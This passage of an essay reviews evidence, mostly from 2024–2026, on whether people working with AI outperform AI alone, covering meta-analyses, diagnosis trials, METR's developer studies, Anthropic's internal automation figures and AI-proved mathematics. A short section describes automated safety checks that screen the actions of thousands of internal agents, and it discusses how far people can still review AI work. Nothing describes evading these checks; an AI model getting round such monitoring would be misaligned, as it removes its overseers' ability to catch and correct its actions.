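Chess also has a limit that research lacks. Once both sides play well enough to draw, better ideas no longer improve the score. In science, a better idea can still lead to further discoveries, so a person's contribution could still matter in research after it had stopped affecting chess results.

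## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

Outside chess, nobody keeps ratings for people, machines and pairs of the two, so researchers give the same task to people working alone, an AI system working alone and people working with the system, then compare the scores. This is the most direct test of whether a person working with the machine still does better than the machine alone. If the person no longer improves the result, that is one possible sign that the interim has ended.

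### What the three scores measure

Augmentation is how much better a person and an AI score together than the person does alone. Synergy is how much better they score together than the better of the two does alone. A study that doesn't test the AI alone can therefore measure augmentation but not synergy.

Most researchers don't test the AI alone. The largest review of experiments with generative AI, from October 2026, contains 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people without it. Only 171 of them, about 9 per cent, include a score for the AI alone.

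*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) explains part of this. Law, ethics or safety may rule out leaving a decision to a machine, in which case the practical question is whether the machine helps the person. Much research on generative AI also concerns users' attitudes and experience rather than their performance. Another reason may be that in open-ended work the AI never works entirely without a person, since someone has to write the request.

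Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples, both from the same set of experiments, that make clear why the missing score matters.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, and the participants came from the same pool and used the same interface. People gained 14 points with the hotel reviews and 9 with the birds, but they would have gained 18 on the reviews by accepting every answer the AI gave. The hotel reviews therefore look like the greater success only if we ignore the AI's own score.

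Experiments measure performance in different units, such as percentages, minutes or marks out of ten. To combine the results, researchers convert them to a common measure called Hedges' g. They divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, and make a small correction for small samples. If people alone average 60 marks, people with AI average 65, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

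### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported all three scores in their 2024 review. They searched more than 5,000 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 74 that qualified, which reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But on average the pairs did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23.

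The average combines two opposite results. Where the person was stronger than the AI, the pair beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54 but better than the person alone by 0.74. Adding the last two figures puts the AI about 1.3 standard deviations ahead of the person, so working with the AI closed a little over half of that gap. This calculation is rough because the averages come from a mixed group of experiments, but it describes the typical case well. In these cases the AI's advice helped people a good deal, and they would have done even better by following all of it.

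The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when they had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27), and seemed to do better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). Only 34 comparisons involved creating something, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines a part that needs human insight with a good deal of routine filling-in that a machine can do.

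The measure of synergy slightly understates how well people and AI perform together. Its baseline is the better of two measured scores, the person's or the AI's, and sometimes that score is higher only by luck. This matters when the person and the AI perform about equally well, and hardly at all when one is far ahead, which is where the largest losses occurred. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI.

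### The 2026 update

Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative. Many only labelled an image or predicted an outcome, and nobody could converse with them in the way Licklider wanted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of papers.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
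| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Comparisons with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Comparisons that included AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap widely, and leaving out 8 outliers among the 54 experiments that tested AI alone reduces it to −0.20. It is therefore not clear that pairs have fallen further behind. Still, conversation by itself did not turn the loss into a gain. One might have expected a gain if the trouble with the older systems had been that people could not question them.

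The update's most encouraging finding for Licklider's scheme is that augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Discussing the earlier review, Malone similarly told MIT Sloan that combinations work best when "each party can do the thing they do better". Licklider based his 1960 table of functions on the same principle.

The evidence for it is weak, though. If there were no real difference in synergy, chance would still produce one at least this large about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Ten such tests would produce at least one result this strong about a quarter of the time, even if none of the features had an effect. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in their tasks or participants. Higher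 synergy also doesn't necessarily mean that the pair did better than both the person and the AI working alone. The 2024 review included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the update. Vaccaro and colleagues wrote the criteria and registered them beforehand. The agents followed citations from an initial set of papers, gathered 15,495 records, and judged 2,403 of them promising from their abstracts. They read those papers where they could and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. The process reruns on a schedule, so the estimates change as new experiments appear.

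An agent built on another company's model checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if 30 papers contain no errors, as many as one in ten of all the papers could still have them, and two models can miss the same errors. The researchers checked another 30 papers per stage themselves, which they call a sanity check rather than a test of reliability.

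The update is also limited to peer-reviewed papers in English. Publication takes months or years, so many of the experiments must have used models much weaker than today's. Current systems would probably have outperformed the people in those experiments by a wider margin.

Few people worked on the largest survey of whether people and AI work well together. The researchers set the goal, defined the criteria and judged the result, and machines did the rest. This is close to Licklider's division of labour, except that he expected people rather than machines to make the difficult judgements of relevance.

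### How a pair does worse than its machine

When the AI proposes an answer and the person accepts or replaces it, the pair's accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person corrects a wrong answer, minus the share in which the person spoils a right one. With the fake hotel reviews, people spoiled 4 more answers in every 100 than they corrected. With the birds, the AI made 27 errors in every 100 answers, and people corrected at least 17 of them.

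A pair can therefore do worse than its AI alone only if the person overrides good advice more often than bad. Accepting bad advice keeps the pair from doing better than the AI and, where the person would have been right, can make the pair do worse than the person would have alone. Where the AI is the stronger partner, a person who trusted it blindly would do better than most of the people in these experiments, though critics of automation usually warn against blind trust.

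To decide when to override the AI, people need to know which partner is right in a given case, and Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are worse at a task are also worse at this. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 88 per cent of the time with the hotel reviews and 95 per cent with the birds. The real pairs were right 69 and 90 per cent of the time, so on that assumption the pairs judging hotel reviews often chose the wrong answer when one partner had the right one. Simulated chess teams had the same difficulty, because a manager who could not identify a weak partner's few good moves could not benefit from them.

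Overconfidence seems to be one cause. In an online fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they distrusted the machine. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers got the best results by letting the AI decide alone when it was confident and leaving the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those cases added almost nothing.

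In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on an experiment with professional recruiters, Collins calculates that those who had a good AI system departed from its recommendations often enough to lower accuracy from 85 to 74 per cent. Collins recommends removing recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them more attentive.

More than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review left the final decision to a person who had received the AI's input. An alternative is to collect the person's and the AI's judgements separately, accept them if they agree, and ask a second person to decide if they do not. Across ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and the detection of growths during colonoscopy, this did better than giving a person the AI's advice. It takes more human time, but it keeps the first person's opinion independent of the AI's.

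### Whether people had a chance to learn

A person can hardly know when to trust an adviser without finding out how often the adviser is right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, a reply first posted in December 2025, that participants in most of the experiments could not find this out.

They went back to all 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session with a median of 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 papers had any condition with such feedback.

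The pairs did slightly better than the stronger partner with feedback (g = 0.12) and worse without it (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who cannot check it.

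This is a reasonable objection to the gloomier readings of the meta-analysis, but it rests on comparisons between different experiments. None of the original researchers gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to test its effect. The result for explanations with feedback also depends on just 24 comparisons.

Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data for three of the experiments and found that, where the necessary information was available, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. Learning to defer removes the loss, but on its own it only brings the pair up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, people must learn which of its answers to reject, which is much harder when it is rarely wrong.

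Feedback is also scarce in much real work. An emergency doctor, for example, may never learn what happened to a patient. An experiment without feedback is more realistic for jobs like this than it looks.

### Doctors and diagnosis

In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it first decides what to ask and what matters in the physical examination, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive. Earlier systems mostly received all the facts at once.

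The test consists of 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which a team at Microsoft turned into something like consultations (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). The doctor or the AI begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole case file. It answers specific questions and reports the results of specific tests, but refuses vague requests and gives no hints. If a test is not in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would reveal that the request was not leading toward the diagnosis. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the treatment would stay largely the same.

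MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor value for money and one checks the panel's work for consistency. In the 2025 version, the panel reduced costs more than it improved accuracy. OpenAI's o3 model alone was right 78.6 per cent of the time and spent $7,850 per case on tests and visits. With the panel, it was right 79.9 per cent of the time and spent $2,397.

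According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the hard cases in the published study. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

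The doctors had an unusually hard task because the journal chooses puzzling cases. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to specialists, whom Microsoft did not test. References alone raised the doctors' score by 14 points, so consulting colleagues might have raised it further. But the machine was also far ahead on the emergency cases, which were much more ordinary.

As EconoTimes describes the study, it compared the system with doctors working individually, not with doctors who used the system. Studies more often test the pair and leave out the AI working alone. The scores can still be used to estimate the most a pair could have achieved by choosing between two diagnoses. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17 per cent of the hard cases. If the doctors were as good on those as on the rest, they would have been right in 36 per cent of them, or about 6 cases in 100. A pair that always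 chose the correct diagnosis when either partner had it would then have scored about 89 per cent. The real limit is probably lower, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for doctors too. A pair could exceed it only by reaching diagnoses that neither partner would have found alone.

A few months earlier, a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from the hospital's emergency department. The researchers graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. Using real records answers the complaint that published cases are tidier than real ones, but this study too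 mainly compared doctors with the model.

The clearest evidence on doctors working with AI is still a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave written cases to 50 physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as their ordinary references. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, yet its answers barely changed those of the physicians who could use it. These doctors did not get even the improvement over working alone that people normally get from AI in these experiments.

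The trial tested an old model and doctors with no training in its use. A good course might have helped them, though it would mostly have taught them to rely on the model. The stronger AI of 2026 makes it harder for a doctor to improve a diagnosis made from a written case, because there are fewer errors left to correct. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. The study will test the system outside a simulation, but again there seems to be no plan to test doctors and the system working together.

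Doctors also do work other than diagnosis, some of which AI cannot do alone. In a colonoscopy, a program can mark suspicious growths on the video, but a doctor has to guide the instrument and remove the growths, so a trial can only test whether the program helps the doctor. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a 2023 trial in everyday practice in which this kind of assistance did not improve detection.

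### Thirty trials and a working life

In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trace the hope of synergy between people and AI back to Licklider's 1960 paper on man-computer symbiosis. They call the rarity of such synergy in experiments the "synergy gap", and they want researchers to evaluate people and AI over sustained periods of work instead of single interactions.

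The typical experiment bears little resemblance to symbiosis. The experimenter states the problem, the AI gives its opinion once, and the person makes a choice, which is closer to getting a second opinion. Licklider had in mind a continuing exchange, much of it spent finding out what the problem is.

The three-way design also excludes some of the cases that interested Licklider most. It requires a score for the person alone and a score for the AI alone, so Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that neither could do without the other. If Licklider was right that people cannot formulate some problems without a computer, the greatest successes of the partnership would not appear in a meta-analysis of this kind.

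The short experiments do establish that, for a well-defined judgement in which the machine is better, a person who has the last word usually makes the result worse. This applies to much of what Licklider assigned to people, such as evaluating results and recognising what is relevant, when somebody else has already posed the question. Longer collaboration would not necessarily change this. People may learn when to overrule the machine, as Berger and colleagues hope, but they may also lose the knowledge they need to do so.

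### Whether people lose their skills

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. Margondai and colleagues describe a study that followed experienced doctors at several centres before and after AI assistance became routine. The share of procedures done without AI in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

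Critics objected that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 doctors, and that it did not report how long they took to withdraw the instrument, which matters because doctors who withdraw it more slowly find more. They also pointed out that the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, as one would expect them to if the doctors had become less skilled. The study is a reason to worry and to measure again, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline.

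Better-established findings from aviation show that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but become worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. Licklider reserved similar tasks for people.

The evidence is stronger for students, because researchers could assign the AI at random. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school mathematics students a chatbot based on GPT-4 to practise with. These students solved more of the practice problems, but on a later exam without the chatbot they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Failing to acquire a skill is not quite the same as losing one, but a profession will eventually lose its skills if beginners do not learn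 them.

Studies of earlier tools are less alarming. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of dozens of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematics. They also cite a review covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though healthier people may use more technology. Calculators did the arithmetic and left the reasoning to the student, whereas a language model can do the reasoning too. It is not yet clear whether this makes language models more harmful than earlier tools.

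Skill loss would also distort the experiments. If doctors who had used AI for years became worse at diagnosis without it, an experiment that compared them with and without AI would find more augmentation than before, even if doctors using AI were no better at diagnosis.

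## Records from workplaces: who does the work and who directs it

In an experiment, the experimenter decides in advance what the person and the AI each do, whereas people at work divide the labour themselves and can change the division from one month to the next as AI improves. Software developers and AI researchers have changed it the most, and their tools log much of what they do, so they have left the best records of how it has changed.

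### METR's trials with developers

The best-known early trial found that AI slowed people down. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and two versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

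Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and after the study they still thought it had saved them 20 per cent.

The developers knew their projects very well, so AI could probably add little to what they knew. A trial at Google the year before produced the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task, and those with AI finished in about 21 per cent less time, though with a wide margin of error.

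METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published the results the following February.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

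Both of the later ranges include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks that AI was speeding developers up by then, and probably by more than it measured, because the study was missing the developers and tasks that benefited most. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

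Some developers also could not say how long a task had taken, because they had set an AI agent to work on it and done something unrelated while they waited. Some ran several agents at once. This makes their work harder to time, but it is also evidence that the work has changed. The time a person spends on a task is much harder to define when they hand it to a machine than when they work on it with the machine.

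METR is considering other designs, such as short, better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. These still need people who will work without it. In the meantime, researchers have to rely more on what developers report. The first trial gives reason to distrust those reports, because its developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, a blog post by VibecodedThis, says that in early 2026 technical workers told METR that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. Company usage figures have a different weakness, which is that employees can game them. The same post reports that Amazon shut down an internal ranking of how much AI its employees used for this reason.

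### Who writes the code

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's filing for a planned public share sale included figures on the company's own use of AI. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as the average for 2024. Months earlier, The Next Web had published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

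The 90 per cent figure measures who wrote the code, not who had the idea for a change, who decided it was worth making or who checked it. The amount of code is an even less reliable guide to the amount of research, because a program can be long without being useful.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much a rise in code output had increased research output. He started from an earlier figure that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code was as good and as concise as before, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output under all the standard economic models he tried. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

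An example much cruder than Kwa's models shows how the two numbers can differ so much. Suppose that research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, so code helps but other things matter more. Eight times the code then gives twice the research, and 45 times the code gives about three and a half times the research. The figures of 8 and 45 have different baselines and may not count the same thing. If they are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, and it is hard to believe that research output rose as much.

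METR has since looked at the research itself. Between August and October 2026 a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises what they concluded:

- Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.
- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies.
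- Faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

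If the estimate is about right, 45 times as much code was accompanied by about twice as much progress. If a machine had done all the preparation that took up 85 per cent of Licklider's thinking time, he could have worked between six and seven times as fast. The gain may have been smaller for AI researchers partly because they also wait for experiments to run, which takes computing power and time no matter who wrote the code.

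### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an estimate of how much of its research and development AI performs. The estimate covers more than coding. It builds on a list by the research group Epoch AI, which divided an AI company's work into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI could automate it.

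Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" has a particular meaning here. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, quotes the company's definition, which is that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people still supervise it. Below that comes collaboration, in which Claude does large chunks of the work under close human direction. About 90 per cent of the work reached at least that level. (The 26 per cent must be part of the 90, since together they would exceed 100.)

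| Claude's role | Share of AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Works fully autonomously | None |
| Leads, under human supervision | 26% |
| Does large chunks under close human direction | About 64% |
| Does less than that | About 10% |

Anthropic made these estimates itself, from ratings by its own models. A Claude model may overrate Claude's work, or may miss a human contribution that left no written record, such as a conversation in a corridor. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it benefits if people think Claude is capable, though it published the figures as part of an argument that the world might need to slow AI development. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company.

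According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, the acceleration at Anthropic came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". This is consistent with the 26 per cent figure, because Claude may lead many tasks without leading the most important ones.

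The position at OpenAI seems similar. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

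### Delegation among ordinary users

AI companies are extreme cases because their staff know the tools well and get new ones early. The largest public record of other people's habits is the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on large samples of conversations with Claude. In the March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sorts these conversations into five types. Two count as automation, in which the user either gives Claude a task outright or lets Claude work through it and passes back only the results or errors. In the other three, the user refines work with Claude, learns about something, or asks Claude to check their work. Anthropic calls these three "augmentation", but "collaborative use" is a clearer name because they describe how people use AI, not whether they do better with it.

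Collaborative use has been slightly more common than automation on Claude.ai, the chat service, for most of the period. According to Anthropic, automation had moved ahead in August 2025, with 49 per cent of conversations to collaborative use's 47. By November, automation had fallen to 45 per cent and collaborative use had risen to 52. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that collaborative use reached 53 per cent in February 2026.

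Businesses that build Claude into their own software work very differently, with automation making up 77 per cent of their uses in Anthropic's September 2025 Index report. PPC Land reports that this share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified. In two of the uses that grew over the same months, one of them automated trading, people hardly ever take part in the individual exchanges.

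The chat figures don't establish that delegation has stopped growing, because a five-minute chat about a recipe counts as much as a request that keeps Claude busy all afternoon. The mix of users has also changed. Many casual users signed up from about February 2026, while heavy users of AI for programming have moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They spend an average of 20 hours a week there, according to Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions. The estimated value of a typical Claude Code task rose by about 25 per cent in seven months, so people seem to be handing over larger jobs.

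A later study examined what people delegate as well as how. In more than half of its roughly 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai and Claude Code, people had delegated consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). The researchers had expected people to keep the important decisions for themselves, or at least that was the common view. However, a consequential task isn't necessarily difficult, and people may still have checked the results.

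### Customer support

Work outside software has often kept a closer partnership. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those who did not. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, change or ignore.

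Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Less experienced workers improved by about twice that, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so beginners seem to have picked up the habits of good workers by using it.

This is much closer to symbiosis than a coding agent that works alone for an hour. The AI made a suggestion at nearly every turn, and the worker decided what to do with it while the customer waited. But the system predates ChatGPT, and the researchers did not test how well the AI would have done without the workers. A company with a 2026 model could reasonably ask whether most of these chats need a person.

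### The 1960 list, applied to AI research

Comparing Licklider's division of labour with current work shows which functions have moved from people to machines. AI research is the best case for this comparison because it involves hypotheses, experiments and results, and AI companies have described who handles them.

| Function | Assigned to in 1960 | In AI research in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating, plotting, retrieving information | Computers | Computers |
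| Writing the program when no routine exists | People | Mostly AI |
| Turning a hypothesis into a test and running it | Computers, with people pointing to the data | Largely AI, under varying amounts of direction |
| Choosing the next step | People | Shared, and moving towards AI |
| Evaluating results | People | People for the main results, AI for much of the rest |
| Setting goals | People | People |

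The clerical work that took up so much of Licklider's day has largely gone, and AI has since quickly taken over programming, which Licklider did not expect computers to do for themselves soon. In an earlier internal survey by Anthropic, its engineers and researchers used Claude most often to fix errors and to learn how existing code worked, which helped them get into a position to think. By mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described engineers who hand over a loosely specified problem and "no longer need to supply the method".

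Judgement has also shifted partly to machines. Anthropic took difficult points from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of what to do next with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice held up in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The comparison may make Claude look better than it is, because people are likely to be at their worst at difficult points. Choosing a next step is also easier than choosing a research question. Still, much of a research project consists of such choices, and Licklider had reserved them for people.

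Evaluation is moving from people to software partly because there is too much for people to evaluate. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). A check precedes every action they take. These checks numbered more than a billion that month, or nearly 400 a second, and about one in 47,000 blocked the action. No staff could make decisions at that rate, so software must make almost all of them. People can look at some of the roughly 20,000 blocked actions, but they depend on software to find them.

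Of the functions Licklider assigned to people, setting goals has shifted least to machines. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Goal-setting was the only human function on which Licklider put a time limit, yet people are keeping it longer than most of the others.

### Partner or supervisor

Licklider expected "very close coupling" between person and machine, with each responding to the other as they worked. A developer who discusses a bug with an AI system and tries its suggestions one by one works this way. So does a researcher who closely directs Claude through a large piece of work. According to Anthropic's figures, this kind of close direction still accounts for more of the company's research than any other arrangement.

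In the 26 per cent that Claude leads, the person instead writes a prompt, does something else, and comes back to review the result. As in the batch processing that Licklider wanted to escape, hours may pass between the request and the answer. The delay matters much less now, because an agent that hits an error corrects it and carries on, whereas in 1960 the job came back with the error in it. But Licklider valued guided trial and error partly because it showed people flaws in their own reasoning. When an agent does the trial and error alone, the person misses most of those lessons, which stay in the agent's log.

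"Supervisor" is therefore the better word for someone who assigns and reviews work. Supervisors have real influence because they decide what the work is for, whereas the operators in SAGE filled in for what the designers had failed to automate. But a supervisor's role becomes more like that of the SAGE operators when people spend their days checking output because the machine produces it faster than they can read it. The Next Web reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

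The same person can work closely with a system and delegate to it in the same week. OpenAI's researchers often run several agent sessions at once, which leaves little attention for each, but they may think hard with a single system about what to try next and then delegate the trials. If so, close coupling would remain at the start of a project, where formulative thinking happens, and disappear from the middle.

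### Whether the human share is necessary

Records of work can show that a person approved a change, but not what would have happened if nobody had. The log looks the same whether people review an agent's work because they catch serious mistakes, because the company has always required a second reviewer, because a law or a customer demands it, or because the company fears what an unsupervised agent might do.

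Some evidence suggests that people are still needed. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the strongest public ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work. Its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's finding about the most important parts of model training also suggests that people are needed. Both findings concern what AI could do alone in late 2026, after a year in which the share of research that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter.

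Caution is clearly another reason people keep a share of the work. OpenAI leaves decisions about releasing its systems to people, and it would presumably do so even if a model made them well, because it considers human control important in itself. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if companies agree to slow down. People could keep a share for such reasons long after it stopped improving the results, and Licklider's interim would then appear to continue in the records after it had really ended.

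Testing for synergy requires scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Developers increasingly refuse to work without AI, so workplaces are losing the score for people alone. They have never had a score for AI alone, because companies rarely let AI work without any supervision. In its trials, METR randomly decided when a developer could use AI, but no trial has randomly decided when a person reviews an agent's work. Researchers could start such a trial with small changes that are easy to undo, then count the faults that turn up later in the reviewed and unreviewed work.

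## Recent discoveries: who made the main intellectual advances

Workplace records measure how much of the work machines do, but Licklider defined the interim by its main intellectual advances, which he expected people and computers to make together. Testing this forecast against a particular advance means asking who chose the problem, found the central idea, and wrote, checked and explained the proof. Mathematics is the best field for this test because AI systems settled several of its most famous open problems in autumn 2026 and the people involved described how.

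### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had wondered since 1852 whether four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that they are. They supposed that some maps needed five colours and considered the smallest one. They argued that it had to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that any map containing one of these arrangements could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five colours. No such smallest map could exist, so no map needs five colours.

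People had the idea, chose the method and wrote the programs, but the computer's results also shaped the work. Appel and Haken spent years running programs, seeing which arrangements caused trouble and changing their rules for drawing up the list. They later wrote that the computer had begun to find strategies cleverer than the ones they would have tried. This is very close to the guided trial and error that Licklider wanted, with people clearly in the lead, and it is a good example, unusual for its time, of the joint advances he forecast.

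Some mathematicians disliked the 1976 computer proof of the four-color theorem because nobody could check it by hand. In 2005, 29 years later, Georges Gonthier completed a version that could be confirmed by a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step. The best-known AI proofs of autumn 2026 came with such a check from the start, in the formal language Lean.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

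OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results on 6 October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) counted 372, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

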